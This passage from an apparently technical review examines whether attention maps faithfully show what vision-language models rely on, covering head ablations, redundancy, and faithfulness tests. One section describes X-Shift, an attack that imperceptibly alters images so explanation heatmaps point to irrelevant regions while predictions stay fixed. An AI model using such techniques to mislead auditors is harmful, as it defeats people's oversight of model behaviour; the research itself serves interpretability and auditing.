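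The effect of noise also depends on which layers receive it. In LLaVA-1.5, noise in layers 2 to 13 lowered accuracy from 48.7% to 30.5%. Noise in layers 12 to 17, which include the layer with the best localization heads, lowered accuracy only to 46.9%, and noise in layers 14 to 25 did not lower it.

Models trained further to reason at length were more fragile. Four such models based on Qwen2.5-VL scored 60% to 73% with their best band of heads replaced, but 9% to 16% with all heads in layers 1 to 27 replaced. Qwen2.5-VL 32B, without that extra training, still scored 79%. The noise may have more chances to cause an error in a long written answer.

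The small improvements may also come partly from how the researchers chose layers and heads. They compared settings on VMC-Bench, which contains questions adapted from three of the other benchmarks. Picking the best of several settings will produce some gains by luck.

### Uninformative or redundant

An attention head still produces an output when its scores are replaced with noise. If the random scores have a standard deviation of 1, the softmax spreads the weight over the equivalent of about 37% of the available tokens, so the output is close to the average of the tokens' value vectors. That average may be an adequate summary when the tokens are similar.

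A head can also contribute to an answer without being necessary. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the lead of "four" over "three", and the rest of the model subtracts 0.5. Disabling one head leaves a lead of 1.5, so the answer stays the same, but disabling all three leaves −0.5, and the answer changes. A map from any of these heads would accurately record part of the computation, even though the model would give the same answer without that head.

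Kim and colleagues found that restoring a few attention heads in a VLM brings back most of an answer's score, but removing the score requires disabling many more. This difference grows with model size. The results suggest that the heads are somewhat redundant, rather than that the learned weights contain no information.

Accuracy may also be too coarse a measure to show the damage. Lan and colleagues deleted three quarters of the image tokens at random, and accuracy on POPE, one of the benchmarks in the noise experiment, fell by only about 3% in LLaVA-1.5 and a 4B Qwen3 model. When they blacked out the object each question was about, LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 87% of the time, compared with 97% before. When they replaced the object with something unrelated, it answered "yes" 63% of the time.

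The models did use the images, since their accuracy fell to near chance without them. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" also fell when the object disappeared, even where the answer stayed the same. Xi and colleagues measured accuracy, which would not reflect such a change. Repeating the noise experiment on MME would be more informative, because hiding the box around the object there reduced LLaVA-1.5's "yes" answers from 74% to 20%.

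One of Xi and colleagues' own results suggests that attention does contain information about the answer. They drew a link between two image patches whenever one gave the other at least 0.1 of its attention in the decoder. For 100 correct answers on POPE, 13.1% of the links touched the object in question, compared with 4.2% for 100 wrong answers. They interpret this gap as misallocated attention in the wrong answers. However, it could partly reflect which questions were in each group, because large objects touch more links and are easier to recognise, and an absent object has no patches to link.

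### What one answer relied on

The best evidence for attention maps comes from interventions. Redirecting gaze heads changes which part of a picture a model describes, and Mann and colleagues found that masking the most attended patches lowers accuracy. These results show that models use attention and that some heads' maps mark what the model draws on, but not that every bright patch on a map contributed to the answer.

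Kim and colleagues also used their regression method for heads to estimate how much each image token added to the answer's score when LLaVA models named the main object in a photograph. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these estimates correlated at 0.70 with attention weights, so attention accounted for about half of their variation. Many highly attended tokens were unnecessary. Only some of the tokens on the object contributed, along with a few in the background, perhaps because the image encoder stores information about the whole scene there.

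Unexpectedly, the model passed the information mainly to the tokens that introduce its reply and almost none of it to the words of the question. A researcher who reads attention from the question's words could therefore miss most of the transfer, at least in this simple task.

An attended region can even count against the answer. Suppose a model answers "three" while attending to the fourth stripe on a shoe, and the stripe has lowered the score of "three" without changing the outcome. The map highlights the stripe as if it supported the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, built a test for this problem. They removed the item to which a method gave the largest weight and measured the change in confidence in the original answer $\hat y$:

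$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

Here $f(x)_{\hat y}$ is the confidence with the full input $x$, and $x^*$ is the removed item. If the item has a positive weight but removing it raises confidence, making $\Delta C$ negative, the explanation fails.

They applied the test to nine explanation methods on text tasks and on VQA networks that current VLMs have since replaced. Most methods often failed, and raw attention was among the worst. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot mark an item as evidence against the answer. Multiplying them by the size of the transformed vectors, one of the remedies listed in *Order in the Court*, did not solve this because the product is never negative either. Multiplying the weights by their gradients helped considerably. The test examines only the item with the largest weight, so a method could pass it and still misrepresent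 the other items.

Testing a map on current VLMs is harder because the question alone may support the answer. Deletion tests remove features in order of importance and track the fall in the model's confidence, while insertion tests add them to an empty input and track the rise. Ky and colleagues ranked explanation methods by such tests on the image and again on the text, and the two rankings were unrelated (τ = −0.06). They therefore proposed to measure synergy, the confidence that image and text produce only in combination:

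$$\Delta = f(I,T) - f(I,\varnothing) - f(\varnothing,T) + f(\varnothing,\varnothing)$$

where $f(I,T)$ is the confidence with image and text, and $\varnothing$ stands for a blanked-out input. If confidence is 0.9 with both, 0.3 with the image alone, 0.5 with the text alone and 0.2 with neither, synergy is 0.3. The full score averages this quantity as the features that a method ranks highest disappear from the input or appear in an empty one.

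Ky and colleagues compared eight methods with a random ranking on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. AttnLRP traces the answer's score back through the network, including its attention layers. LLaVA-CAM and TAM (the token activation map) were designed for vision-language models.

| Method | Average synergy score | Advantage over random, adjusted for model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
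| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input times gradient | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random ranking | 0.073 | 0 |

The three methods that track attention through the layers score highest, and the researchers call them the most faithful. Their lead over a random ranking is statistically significant but small relative to the standard deviation of scores for individual questions, which is 0.10 to 0.14. The random ranking reaches more than 70% of the best score.

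Rollout's high ranking is surprising, because its maps do not depend on the model's answer and it did badly in most of the comparisons in earlier sections. One possible reason is that the synergy score also depends on how well a method ranks the words of the question, so a method could score well without producing a good map of the image. The comparison did not include the plain average of attention weights or maps from selected heads, so it is not direct evidence for either.

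### Moving the map without changing the prediction

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) shows a different weakness in CLIP, a model that encodes an image and a text separately and scores how well they match. Its attack, X-Shift, searches for invisible changes to an image that move the explanation heatmap to a chosen irrelevant region, keep the prediction the same and affect as little of the image as possible. The attacker needs access to the model's gradients but does not alter the model. The attack worked across several versions of CLIP, several explanation methods and three image datasets. Ordinary attacks that aim to change the prediction did not move the heatmaps in the same way, even when they altered the image much more.

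This avoids one of the objections to the 2019 experiments with alternative weights, because the trained model itself produces the new map. But the altered image is a different input, and the model may have reached the same prediction from different parts of it, in which case the new map could be accurate. Deleting the newly highlighted region from the altered image would help to test this. If that left the prediction unchanged but removing the original object changed it, the map would be misleading.

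*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* shows that a stable prediction does not guarantee a stable map, so people who audit models have reason to be cautious. CLIP does not generate text, so the result may not carry over to VLMs that write their answers.

### When the map matches the evidence

A map could match human evidence better than a more faithful map does, for instance when the model uses information about an object that it has stored in background tokens.

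Attention that misses the evidence could still be a warning sign. In some of the errors in *SPD-Faith Bench*, attention to the difference between two photographs was negligible and the model appeared to guess. But when Mann and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was right, using 11 features of the attention maps, it succeeded only 52% to 55% of the time, close to chance. Like their simpler measures of focus, these features describe only the maps.

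Even a map that is both faithful and plausible does not show that the model reasoned soundly. Suppose one model counts the stripes on a shoe, while another recognises the brand from its stripes and recalls that its logo has three. Both depend on the same image patches, so their maps could be identical, and blacking out the stripes could change both answers. Adding a fourth stripe would distinguish them, because only the model that counts would change its answer to "four". When Vo and colleagues changed logos in this way, the five models they tested mostly gave the usual number.
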